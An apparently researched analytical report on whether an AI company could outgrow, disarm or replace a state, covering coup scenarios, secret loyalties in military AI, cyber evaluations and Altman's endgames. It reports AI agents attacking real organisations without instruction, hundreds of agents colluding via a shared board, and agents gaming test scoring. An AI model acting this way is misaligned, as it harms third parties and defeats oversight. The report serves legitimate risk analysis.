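AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure by a different method. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which show what every industry buys from every other, to estimate how quickly an economy could reproduce all its equipment if machines did the work for free. The estimate is about a year, whereas output now takes a few decades to double. In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, the physicist Damon Binder argues that output could double annually even under heavy regulation, and that scarce raw materials would not stop growth, although thermodynamics limits its speed.

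Annual doubling of capital would transform the world, but it would not let a company with a lead of months outgrow a national economy. The company's capital would need to double about every month, and the evidence that this is possible is much weaker than the evidence for annual doubling. The tenfold rise from AI-directed labour would not help the company much either, because other people own the factories where that labour would work.

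### The distance from today's revenue

The largest AI companies are still very small compared with the American economy. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue, its recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Davidson's round figures put US output at about $25 trillion a year, so Anthropic's revenue equals 0.3 per cent of it and would have to double a little more than eight times to match it. If the economy were a third larger, matching it would take less than half a doubling more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*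 (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 per cent in the third quarter, after more than 140 per cent in the second. At 47 per cent a quarter it would reach $25 trillion in under four years, but the growth rate has just fallen by two thirds, so it is a poor basis for a forecast. US output is also growing, at an annual rate of 6.2 per cent in current dollars according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

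Revenue also exaggerates a company's share of an economy. GDP counts value added, which is a company's sales minus what it buys from other companies. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure from January to September 2026, or 57 per cent of its revenue, according to HeadTopics's *アンソロピック11月19日にIPO 公開価格1株70〜78ドル、最大644億ドル調達へ* (2026). Most of that money probably counts as the value added of cloud and chip companies. If only the remaining 43 per cent is Anthropic's own, it needs about nine and a half doublings. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are also not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). OpenAI lost $10.9 billion from operations on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's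 *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Unless its wages and depreciation exceeded that loss, its value added was negative.

Davidson's company gets its $1 trillion because its AI has become far better than anyone else's, not from growth at present rates. By comparison, Anthropic expected about $84.6 billion from its planned stock market listing and a related private sale of shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is about a twelfth of $1 trillion.

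### Kokotajlo's argument that trade would be enough

After the essay appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, argued in a public exchange with Davidson that a company might outgrow the rest of the world by trading with it. The company would sell ordinary products made with superhuman AI, such as software, drugs and advice, and spend the proceeds on raw materials and labour. It would use these to build self-reproducing robots and factories. Its customers would get good products and its suppliers would get paid, but only the company would own an industry that doubled every few weeks. Eventually it would need nothing more from its trading partners, and their money would be nearly worthless because the company would keep its best AI and machines for itself.

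Davidson doubted that others would fall so far behind, since they could copy what the company sold. Kokotajlo replied that human engineers take months to dismantle a product and learn to make it, so if the company were advancing at 100 times the normal pace, every copy would be obsolete before it reached the market. Davidson answered that the imitators would have AI too, and that he saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying.

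Kokotajlo and Davidson turned out to disagree about how good the imitators' AI would be. Kokotajlo was imagining rivals six months behind in the middle of an intelligence explosion, when six months is an enormous gap. Davidson granted that copying might then be too slow, but he argued that the explosion would level off at some point and the rivals would soon have equally good AI. If the industrial build-up still had years to go, they would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo thought the build-up would overlap with the explosion, so the leader would own more than half of the useful capital before anyone caught up. As an extreme case, he put the chance that superhuman AI could design and build microscopic self-copying machines within three months at between 5 and 50 per cent. Davidson agreed that it was above 5 per cent.

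Davidson and Kokotajlo also argued about ASML, which makes the machines used to manufacture chips. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the next company to develop superhuman AI. Kokotajlo suggested that the leading AI company might hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson replied that even a much cleverer competitor would lose months, because ASML keeps important knowledge on offline computers and in its employees' heads, and its equipment took its suppliers many years to produce. But he conceded that waiting would not work for ASML if the leader sabotaged every rival for years, and said this was probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

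Davidson has the better case if the company's lead is short, because a delay of a few months would then use up most of it. Kokotajlo's version works if the company can make its monopoly last, but a company that relies on years of sabotage is no longer growing by peaceful trade.

### What suppliers, governments and customers could demand

Suppliers already get a large share of what AI companies earn. Anthropic paid $5 billion for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which turned the previous quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A company that has to expand quickly pays what the owners of spare capacity ask. Observer puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with some running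 to 2045. Seven suppliers and partners, including TSMC, Nvidia and Broadcom, also agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares, according to Rzeczpospolita, so they would share in any later gains.

A company with superhuman AI could bargain harder because every supplier would want its services, but it would also be in much more of a hurry. Suppose its capital could double every month, but it had to give suppliers half of the new machines. Its capital would then grow by half each month, and would take about 15 months instead of 8.6 to go from $1 trillion to $400 trillion. The suppliers would also own machines that could copy themselves.

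A government could do the same through taxes. Factories in Germany add to German GDP, whoever owns them, and Germany can tax what they produce. Davidson made this point in the exchange, and Kokotajlo accepted that other countries would collect a substantial part of the profits if the country with superhuman AI let them. But he doubted whether the money would buy anything that mattered. A government that foresaw this could ask for robots or computing capacity instead of money.

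The company's output in the United States could not exceed American GDP, because it is part of American GDP. As it grew, the company would instead become most of the economy and by far the largest possible source of tax, and the government could spend more as long as the company paid. If it refused, the state could seize its property, and the company's economic size would not determine who prevailed.

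Customers could refuse to trade with the company, and together they would have good reason to. In Davidson's model, a participant with less than half of world output shrinks towards nothing, relative to the rest, if the others trade only among themselves. A company that starts with a fraction of 1 per cent needs other people's materials and labour for most of its growth. But each customer would gain from buying, even if customers as a whole ended up worse off, and a hospital would not turn down a cure to preserve the balance of economic power. An effective refusal would therefore probably have to come from governments. Kokotajlo is confident that even a small country could outgrow the world if no one attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo, and he suspects that even the embargo might fail. Competition between AI companies would also help customers. According to Davidson, if several of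 them bid for German factories, the factories' owners might keep most of the gains, whereas a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains itself.

### Resources nobody owns yet

Even a company that had outgrown everyone else would lose its advantage when growth slowed and the others caught up. Davidson's other main argument is that a leader could make its advantage permanent by taking resources in space before then. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, and nobody owns the rest. A country with 90 per cent of world output might use its temporary lead to occupy 90 per cent of the solar system's resources.

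Davidson is less sure that a leader could take a larger share of the resources in space than it already has of world output. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of those resources, particularly if other countries saw this coming and hurried to claim theirs. It would get nearly everything only if arriving first let it shut out later arrivals, and Davidson leaves open whether arriving first would do that.

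The same reasoning applies to a company, but a company would have to launch its rockets from some state's territory, and that state could forbid the launches. Once in space, the company would have no legal claim to what it had taken and could keep it only if it could keep others away. Davidson presents economic growth as a route to dominance that needs no aggression, but in the final stage a company would have to be able to use force, or to stop its host state from using force.

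## Whether a company could match or disable a state's armed force

However rich a company became, a government could still send soldiers to take its factories. The company would be safe only if it could fight those soldiers, stop them from coming or command them. In their Forethought study *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a handful of people with advanced AI might gain that much force, even in an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. A chief executive would start with only security guards, unlike a head of state, who already commands an army.

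### Three risk factors and a very large workforce

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons design, strategy, cyber attack and similar fields. They stress that this is far beyond the systems of 2025, and identify three ways such AI would make coups easier.

An institution could replace its staff with AI that is loyal to one person, an arrangement called singular loyalty. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order, and replacing them with machines would remove that check. This mainly helps people who already hold office. A president can openly demand that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, but the head of a company has to get their obedience covertly. The company would need to build secret loyalties into the systems it sells to the army, which could also let it steer a government without violence. Exclusive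 access to the most capable AI is another factor. A company has this by default with any model it has not released, whereas a president would have to intervene in the company to get it.

Exclusive access to AI systems would give a company an enormous workforce. *AI-Enabled Coups* estimates that one company could run the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain by 2030. The estimate accounts for AI working all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as many as an American employee. The range spans a factor of 10,000 because the brain may perform anywhere from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

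About 20 million people do research and development worldwide. The upper estimate of the number of AI workers is 2,500 times that, and the lower estimate is a quarter of it. Even the lower figure might exceed the number of people who design weapons, but it would not by itself give the company many times the research effort of the whole world. The AI workers in both estimates have no bodies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar quote an estimate that a humanoid robot now costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 after mass production, but they accept that robots need much more development before they can do everything people do.

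### Why a small force has sometimes been enough

The company would not have to defeat the whole army. According to *AI-Enabled Coups*, the rest of the armed forces did not intervene when 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, when 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, or when ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

In *46*, an episode of his AI safety podcast, Filan (2025) asked Davidson how a third of an army could beat the other two thirds. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson answered that soldiers do not want to kill one another, so they support whichever side they expect to win. Plotters occupy a radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the generals support them, and wait. Officers who hate the new government stay quiet because they cannot tell how many others hate it too. Davidson therefore thinks it would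 be enough for a coup if 10 per cent of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also interviewed him, summarises his view of the history as suggesting that "maybe only 10,000 obedient military drones" could seize power.

The historical cases support a weaker claim than this. They are all successes, so they do not show how often such small forces fail. The plotters were also soldiers, and other soldiers could imagine serving under them. A chief executive who announced on the radio that he now ruled the United States would have no military rank and no known friends among the generals, and officers would have little reason to think that everyone else had already accepted him. Filan and Davidson themselves mention Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian mercenary leader who marched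 towards Moscow with his own army and then gave up.

*AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that someone with superior cyber abilities could enter military communications and make it seem that a coup had already succeeded. If most officers took advice from the same AI system, whoever secretly controlled it could have it tell all of them at once that resistance was pointless. Neither method needs robots, but both work only while officers believe the deception, and a few well-known generals denying it on television might be enough to end it.

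Seizing power is also easier than governing afterwards. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that handed power back because much of society was dissatisfied and would not cooperate. Unlike past military governments, a company with millions of AI workers could replace many of the people who refused to work for it.

### Building a private force

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes two military routes for people with exclusive access to advanced AI, and the more obvious one is to build new weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar admit that building a serious force is currently "inherently slow and visible". It takes many people a long time, and the state would notice a private army and shut it down well before it became dangerous.

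They expect AI to remove both obstacles. One company's AI could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and once robots did the manufacturing, there would be no workers to alert the authorities. Davidson gave Filan a similar explanation of why arms manufacturers have never used their own products to seize power. Their weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the law, and several manufacturers would have to conspire. A single dominant AI company with autonomous weapons would need neither soldiers nor co-conspirators.

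A frontier AI company could easily afford a large drone force. At an assumed price of $1 million each, 10,000 drones would cost $10 billion, just over half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Outgrowing the American economy would take $100 trillion of machinery, so force is by far the cheaper way to gain the power of a state.

The physical work is the difficult part. A factory needs a site, electricity and deliveries of metal, motors and chips, and the suppliers know what they have sold. New weapons also need testing. Simulation can replace some trials, but nobody knows how reliable an untried weapon is, and people staging a coup cannot stop for a year to fix faults. Testing is also the kind of slow, expensive work that AI is likely to speed up least.

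Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe a company that openly builds a huge civilian industry of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make weapons. The company needs no secrecy until the last moment, because the same factory can make delivery drones or military ones. For this reason, they want governments to supervise factories based on what they could produce rather than what they make now.

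This answers the objection about visibility, but the company would first need the industrial growth, which probably takes years. During those years, every politician and general could see who owned most of the country's robots. The government in the scenario first responds with a lawsuit, when it is already too late.

A smaller version of this scenario would avoid the long build-up. Davidson suggested to Filan that a few automated factories, perhaps set up as part of a military research project, might quickly produce weapons far better than the army's. But he said it was "basically unclear" whether this could work, and that it depends on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence.

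The 80,000 Hours interview gives three historical examples of power gained through new military technology: the longbow, with which a tiny English force defeated the French; the industrial technology behind the British Empire; and the nuclear bomb. They show that a technical lead can outweigh numbers. However, the longbow and the bomb belonged to states that already had armies and were fighting enemies abroad, whereas a company would have to develop its weapons within reach of the police force it hoped to defeat.

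### Turning the state's own machines against it

A company could instead use weapons the state has already built. If an army replaced many of its soldiers with autonomous systems, a company with a large lead in cyber ability might take control of some of them and disable others with software alone.

In 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar judged that military systems were neither autonomous enough nor common enough to enable a coup. They expect competition between states to change that. Rapid progress in weapons would make each military afraid of falling behind, and commanders could dismiss the danger of a coup as theoretical. One company's AI might also design most of the new systems. If it reused the same software in all of them, a few flaws could make most of them vulnerable. An AI with a secret loyalty could insert those flaws deliberately.

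Davidson was more doubtful when he spoke to Filan a few months later. He expected an automated military to consist of hundreds of specialised systems working together in complicated ways, rather than a general-purpose model directly controlling every drone and robot. Somebody planning a coup would need to control enough of these systems at once. Contractors might have people or other AI systems check the designs. The armed forces already defend themselves against Chinese spies, and those defences would also work against a disloyal supplier. Davidson thought that gaining control of enough systems might turn out to be impossible.

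Hidden loyalties are also risky for the company because, if it stores a copy of the model, an investigator may discover the loyalty five years later with a test that did not exist when the company sold the system. Having two competing suppliers would make the danger to the state much smaller. In Davidson's example, OpenAI's system controls a robot and Anthropic's system can switch it off.

The routes differ in how much they require of the company and how much of the state.

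| Route | Physical equipment the company needs | What the state must have done first |
|---|---|---|
| Build a private force | Factories, materials, robots and weapons | Failed to notice the build-up or to stop it |
| Plant secret loyalties in military AI | None, because the state provides the weapons | Bought autonomous forces designed with the company's AI |
| Seize autonomous forces by hacking | None, because the state provides the weapons | Replaced many soldiers with machines |
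| Disable forces by hacking | None, but robots or people to hold territory afterwards | Come to depend on computer networks |
| Fake the success of a coup | None | Come to rely on shared channels or on one AI adviser |

A company could use a private force against a military that still consists mostly of people. It could also disable such a military's equipment or fake a coup, but neither would give the company a force of its own, and the state would still have infantry even if its drones stopped flying. The company could defy the state while the confusion lasted, but it would need people or machines to guard the ministries in order to govern.

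### What AI could do in cyberspace in 2026

The software routes depend on cyber ability, which improved quickly in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability in simulated networks called cyber ranges, where a model has to complete a long series of steps that each depend on the one before. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company. AISI had told it to attack and had given it access to part of the network. Two years earlier, according to AISI, the best models could barely do beginners' tasks.

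AISI also runs shorter tests of individual skills. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview had an average success rate of 68.6 per cent on the expert-level tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 71.4 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, averaged 52.4 per cent. GPT-5.5 also completed a full network simulation.

The simulated networks are easier targets than real ones. They have no defenders or common security tools, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore cannot say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. A military network should be well defended, and its operators can disconnect it during an attack.

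*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports a later test on more realistic targets: current, commercially available software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. On easy tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On medium tasks, the rate rose from 15 to 30 per cent. Despite this very large improvement, Astra still failed 70 per cent of the time on medium tasks, and a plan that has to take over many different military systems at once cannot tolerate many failures.

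In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, one level above "High" and the first of its models to reach that level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber abilities. This is an openly announced form of exclusive access. A company can have sound safety reasons for such an arrangement, but someone trying to seize power would want it too.

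None of this yet gives one company the lead that *AI-Enabled Coups* says it would need. OpenAI matched Anthropic's score on AISI's expert tasks. In AISI's tests, V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In 2025, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months. AISI warns that this does not show whether open-weight models will soon make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

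### Break-ins that nobody ordered

AI agents also attacked real targets in 2026 without being told to. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems, according to Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test*. The institute had been running a routine cyber test with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including attacks on real people and organisations. AISI knew of no resulting harm.

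Anthropic and OpenAI have had similar accidents while testing their models. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. That same month, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on a shared board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

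These cases are in one respect better evidence of ability than the simulations, because the victims were real. The Hugging Face attack also shows that hundreds of agents can work together against an outside target, as a serious cyber campaign would require.

These incidents are not evidence that a company was seeking power. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them. AISI, a government body, ran the July 28 test. Anthropic also announced its break-ins, whereas a company that wanted to overthrow its government would have had good reason to hide such abilities.

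If anything, the incidents would worry someone planning a coup, who would need systems that act on command, all at once, and do nothing conspicuous beforehand. AISI reported in September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through something it trusts, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The attacks all took place in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It would be dangerous for a plotter to rely on software that attacks the wrong target in more than a quarter of its trials.

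Filan raised a related point with Davidson. A chief executive who was 95 per cent sure that an AI was loyal to him and had no hidden aims would still be accepting a one-in-twenty chance that his coup would put the AI in power. People with comfortable lives might not take that risk. Davidson replied that a company willing to sell the model widely would already have accepted most of the danger, though he granted that real concern about disloyal AI would make its leaders hesitate.

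### Soldiers, nuclear weapons and data centres

A state under attack from a company would have advantages that it lacks against a foreign enemy. It would not need its nuclear weapons, which would be nearly useless against a company with offices in its own cities. They would matter more after a takeover, because a company that had taken over the US government would still have to deal with other nuclear powers, which might not accept its control of the American arsenal.

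Soldiers and police are more useful, because they can reach the company's leaders and its machines. Data centres are large and fixed in place. A government can stop one without bombing it, by cutting the electricity or ordering the owner to turn off the computers. AI companies also rent much of their compute from other firms, which must obey the law too. The enormous AI workforce described in *AI-Enabled Coups* exists only while those computers are running. An executive who fled with a copy of the model would need another country willing to supply chips, and would then depend on that country's government.

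The company could prepare for this by spreading its work over many sites and countries, or by threatening to disrupt hospitals, banks and power stations if anyone moved against it. Such a threat might deter a government for a while, particularly if the damage would continue after the data centres had stopped. But the government would then know it was dealing with an armed enemy, and few governments would leave the company alone for the months or years it needed to build a force of its own.

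The state's advantage over a company is greatest before it automates its own defence. In June 2026 the US government could force Anthropic to switch off two models with a written order, with little consequence beyond angering some customers. If the army's drones, planning and communications later ran on Anthropic's data centres, the government could not shut those data centres down without disarming itself.

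## Scenarios in which a company replaces the state

A company that openly defied its government would face soldiers and police long before it could match them. In the best-known story of a company replacing the state, the company takes over the work of government piece by piece and avoids this confrontation because nobody knows who is behind the takeover.

### Tegmark's Omega Team

Max Tegmark (2017), a physicist at MIT, opens his book *Life 3.0* with a story about the Omega Team, a small group inside a technology company. Nautilus reprinted the story as *The Last Invention of Man*. The team has secretly built Prometheus, an AI that is exceptionally good at programming other AI systems. The chief executive has warned the team that powerful governments would do almost anything, including kidnapping, to shut the project down or steal the code.

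The team starts Prometheus on a Friday morning. By evening, its tenth version is earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Every dollar spent renting Amazon's computers brings in more than two dollars about eight hours later. To avoid attention, the team limits its earnings to about $1 million a day and decides against hacking companies for inside information to trade on. It also rejects making computer games, because a complicated program on customers' machines might let Prometheus escape.

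The team chooses films instead. A media company with no public link to the team sells animated series made by Prometheus, and pretends to buy them from producers in places such as Yakutsk, where few journalists will go to check. After three months, the company takes in over $100 million a day. The team uses the money to build data centres through shell companies and to hire engineers around the world. It gives the engineers research reports written by Prometheus, which they believe came from colleagues at other sites. Within two years, the team has far better computer hardware than anyone else and keeps it to itself. Companies that it secretly owns sell new batteries, drugs and robots. As robots replace most workers in manufacturing, transport and farming, these companies hire many of those who lost their jobs for community projects.

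The team gains political power last. It sets up free news channels without advertising, often one for each side in a divided country. About two years after the launch, once viewers trust the channels, the team starts using them to calm old conflicts and build support for seven slogans. Five of these weaken states: tax cuts, cuts in social services, cuts in military spending, free trade and open borders. Parties that adopt the slogans win landslides with candidates whom Prometheus has picked. The companies also found a Humanitarian Alliance, whose budget eventually dwarfs those of all governments combined. Many people feel more loyal to the Alliance than to their own governments, which still exist but have little left to do.

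### Where a real government could have noticed

Each stage would leave traces that an ordinary official could find without suspecting that superhuman AI was involved.

| Stage | What the team gains | What a government could see |
|---|---|---|
| Online tasks | $1 million a day | Payments to thousands of workers who do not exist |
| Films | Over $100 million a day | Payments to film producers who have no film crews |
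| Data centres | Its own computing capacity | Large orders for land and hardware from companies with hidden owners |
| Industry | The leading products in most fields | A flood of remarkable patents and the spread of robots |
| News | The trust of viewers | Purchases of news channels, and bribes |
| Elections and the Alliance | Most of the work of government | Its own shrinking budget |

A million dollars a day might attract a fraud investigator, but it would not worry senior government officials. The film company's $100 million a day, however, comes to $36.5 billion a year, and any tax authority would want to know where a business of that size made its profits. A few searches and arrests at this stage could end the plan. Two years later, investigators would have to report to politicians who had taken the team's donations, and the team would own the country's most trusted news channels. The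 state therefore has its best chance to stop the plan early, when it has the least reason to think that anything important is happening.

The story also depends on many people keeping quiet, including the lawyers who arrange the hidden ownership. In October 2026, remarks a chief executive made to his staff at an internal OpenAI meeting reached the press within days. A hand-picked team would be more discreet than a whole company, but it would have to keep the secret for years.

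A company in 2026 would not need to hide as much. Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2026, earned by openly selling AI, was more than twice the film company's. A modern Omega Team could also sell AI openly and conceal only how good its best model was and its plans for that model. Rivals would be a bigger problem. In Tegmark's story, no one else builds a comparable AI for several years, whereas leads have recently lasted weeks or months. A competitor or an intelligence agency with a system nearly as good might recognise what the company was doing.

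Buying the world's loyalty would also cost more than any company could now afford. Tegmark points out that the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4 per cent of global income before Prometheus, so the team can win their votes with a modest share of its profits. Global income is about $100 trillion a year, so doubling what these people earn would cost about $4 trillion a year. That is about fifty times Anthropic's annualized revenue, and the company could afford it only with the extraordinary growth described in the economic scenarios.

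The takeover is mostly peaceful, but it ends with the team using coups and uprisings to remove a few dictators and others who refuse to be bought. The story does not explain how this would work against a government that controls its own media and has nuclear weapons.

### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship" at OpenAI

When OpenAI was still small, its founders worried that a single laboratory could rule the world. Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, *Musk v. Altman*, made many of their emails public. Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he distrusted Google DeepMind and its head, Demis Hassabis. In September 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit version of OpenAI, Musk wanted control of it. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, objected in an email on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He said that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could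 create an "AGI dictatorship", and that OpenAI therefore should not adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

Sutskever's argument did not require Musk to have bad intentions. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but the structure he was asking for would have left that choice to him. Sutskever also questioned why Sam Altman was so keen to be chief executive.

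Altman got the job, and the founders relied on a personal promise to limit his power. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a *New Yorker* account that Altman agreed to resign if the other two thought it necessary. All three men confirm the pact, which Brockman calls informal, but Altman disputes that he offered it in exchange for the title. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Altman and used it in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

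According to Willison (2026), another email from the lawsuit shows Altman telling the board in October 2022 that OpenAI should release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. Many companies try to undercut possible competitors, and doing so is much milder than ruling them.

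The emails are good evidence that people close to the technology took the danger seriously, but weak evidence that it was real. The founders were competing for control of OpenAI, so each had a reason to warn about the others' ambitions. They also assumed that whoever controlled AGI could overcome a government, which is the claim in dispute.

### Altman's three endgames

Altman returned to the subject in the week of October 13, 2026, when he described to OpenAI's staff three possible outcomes of the AI race. The Information, a technology news site, reported his remarks on October 19.

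The first outcome is an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Infobae, it would audit the most powerful systems before release and monitor the world's use of compute. Altman and two colleagues proposed something similar in 2023, and he apparently still prefers it. The agency would need every country that builds frontier models, including China, to cooperate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a related proposal that centres on joint regulation by the United States and China. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, and starts from a world heading for either destruction or "permanent techno-oligarchy".

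Altman called the second outcome the "Demis plan", after an idea Hassabis had proposed about ten years earlier. The leading laboratories would merge or work through a single organization like the physics laboratory CERN, and supply models to participating countries. The plan is cooperative, although OpenAI's founders had feared in 2017 that Hassabis could become a dictator.

In the third outcome, which Altman called the "Eliezer plan", one developer builds self-improving AI first, gains overwhelming economic power and uses it to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI systems. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes him as saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He said he included it only for completeness. In July he had told a podcast that it would be terrible for one company, person or model to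 have more power than the rest of the world combined, even if this made the world safer for a while.

Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"* suggests that "melting" might only mean cutting off rivals' access to computing power. A company could do that by buying up the supply of chips, and a competition authority could try to stop it. "Melting" could also mean disabling other people's chips by force or hacking, which would be a crime and, if the chips belonged to a foreign government, might be an act of war. To prevent everyone else from building advanced AI, the company would have to override governments as well as competitors, and if it succeeded, it would pass the test of sovereignty.

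Altman's disapproval does not make this outcome less likely. 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* reports that he conceded that the first two plans need large-scale coordination between companies or governments, and that OpenAI cannot give way to its competitors for now. According to Inc. Russia, he also complained that there were hardly any workable proposals for a "speed limit" on AI development. The third outcome needs no agreement and could follow from a race that continued until one company pulled far enough ahead.

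OpenAI plans to choose within a year which course to support. Jagran Josh's *Why Sam Altman Rejects GPU Monopoly for Safe AI Development* quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI has also begun an internal effort, called "pacing 2.0", to set limits on AI that can continuously improve itself. Such limits might slow the company down, but it can also remove them because it sets them itself.

### What Yudkowsky meant by burning GPUs

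The "Eliezer plan" is named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist whose essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) addresses a different danger. He expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless its developers solve problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. Even if one careful developer succeeded, a careless one could cause the catastrophe soon afterwards. The careful developer would therefore need to use its AI for a "pivotal act", an action powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a deadly system. The essay gives the destruction of GPUs as an example.

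Yudkowsky's example of such an act was to burn all GPUs, using tiny machines that would find them anywhere in the world. He said in the same essay that he did not advocate this. He chose it to show roughly how powerful an AI would have to be to prevent the disaster, and he thought the machines would be needlessly difficult to make safe. Since then he has called for governments to agree on a worldwide halt, which is much closer to the first of Altman's outcomes than to the third.

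Altman's version therefore changes both the method and the purpose. His company uses economic power and ends up with a monopoly, whereas the aim in Yudkowsky's example is to prevent extinction, not to profit. The label is fair in one respect, since in both cases a single developer decides for all governments, without their consent, whether they may have advanced AI. Inc. Russia reports that some employees took the label as a dig at Anthropic because of Yudkowsky's connections there.

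### Why a company would struggle to govern openly

A company that had disabled its rivals would still have to rule, and it would lack legitimacy because no one had elected its chief executive to govern a country. Forethought adds that corporate governance is meant for running businesses and has never been tested on political power. By default, a company's AGI would obey either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. In the second case, the chief executive might still outwit the board, win it over or ignore it. Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 makes this easier to imagine. If the board did keep control, power would belong to the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society.

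A company also depends on the state's courts for its own existence. The Omega Team owns its empire through a long chain of intermediaries. If the managers of its Finnish solar company stopped obeying, the team would need a Finnish judge to confirm that it was the owner. A company that had replaced the state would have to settle such disputes itself. Its AI might be an excellent judge, but somebody would still have to make the losing side comply. Private guards could do this only if the police let them or if they were strong enough to replace the police.

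Other countries could refuse to deal with the new ruler, seize its foreign property and shelter its opponents. A company might try to prevent this by setting governments against one another. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* cites former employees who say that OpenAI once considered such a plan. OpenAI disputes that anyone took it seriously.

Tegmark suggests that people might come to prefer the company to the state. The Alliance provides better schools and services than governments do, and its popularity grows until few people mind who is in charge. Gratitude could win the company considerable support, particularly where the existing government is corrupt or weak. But people can like a company's clinics without agreeing to let it imprison them, and the Alliance would learn how much authority it had only when it gave an unpopular order.

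Open defiance also gives the government a reason to act while it still can. The state has greater force, can monitor the company, and can take control of it, or threaten to, once it becomes dangerously powerful. For these reasons, Forethought thinks a company is less likely to become a world government than a project run by one or more governments. It expects the government to eventually take control of a private project, but hastily and without other countries taking part.

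Its argument depends on timing. According to the same note, the first project to build superintelligence might quickly raise its own army or disarm every other military without bloodshed. If a company could do that before officials understood what it had, the state's initial advantage in force would not save it. This is why the Omega Team hides, and why a company would be unwise to begin by announcing that it now ruled. Even a company that no longer feared the government would have little reason to abolish it, because a president and a congress who took the company's orders could supply the legitimacy, courts and police that the company lacked.

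## Ruling through a captured state

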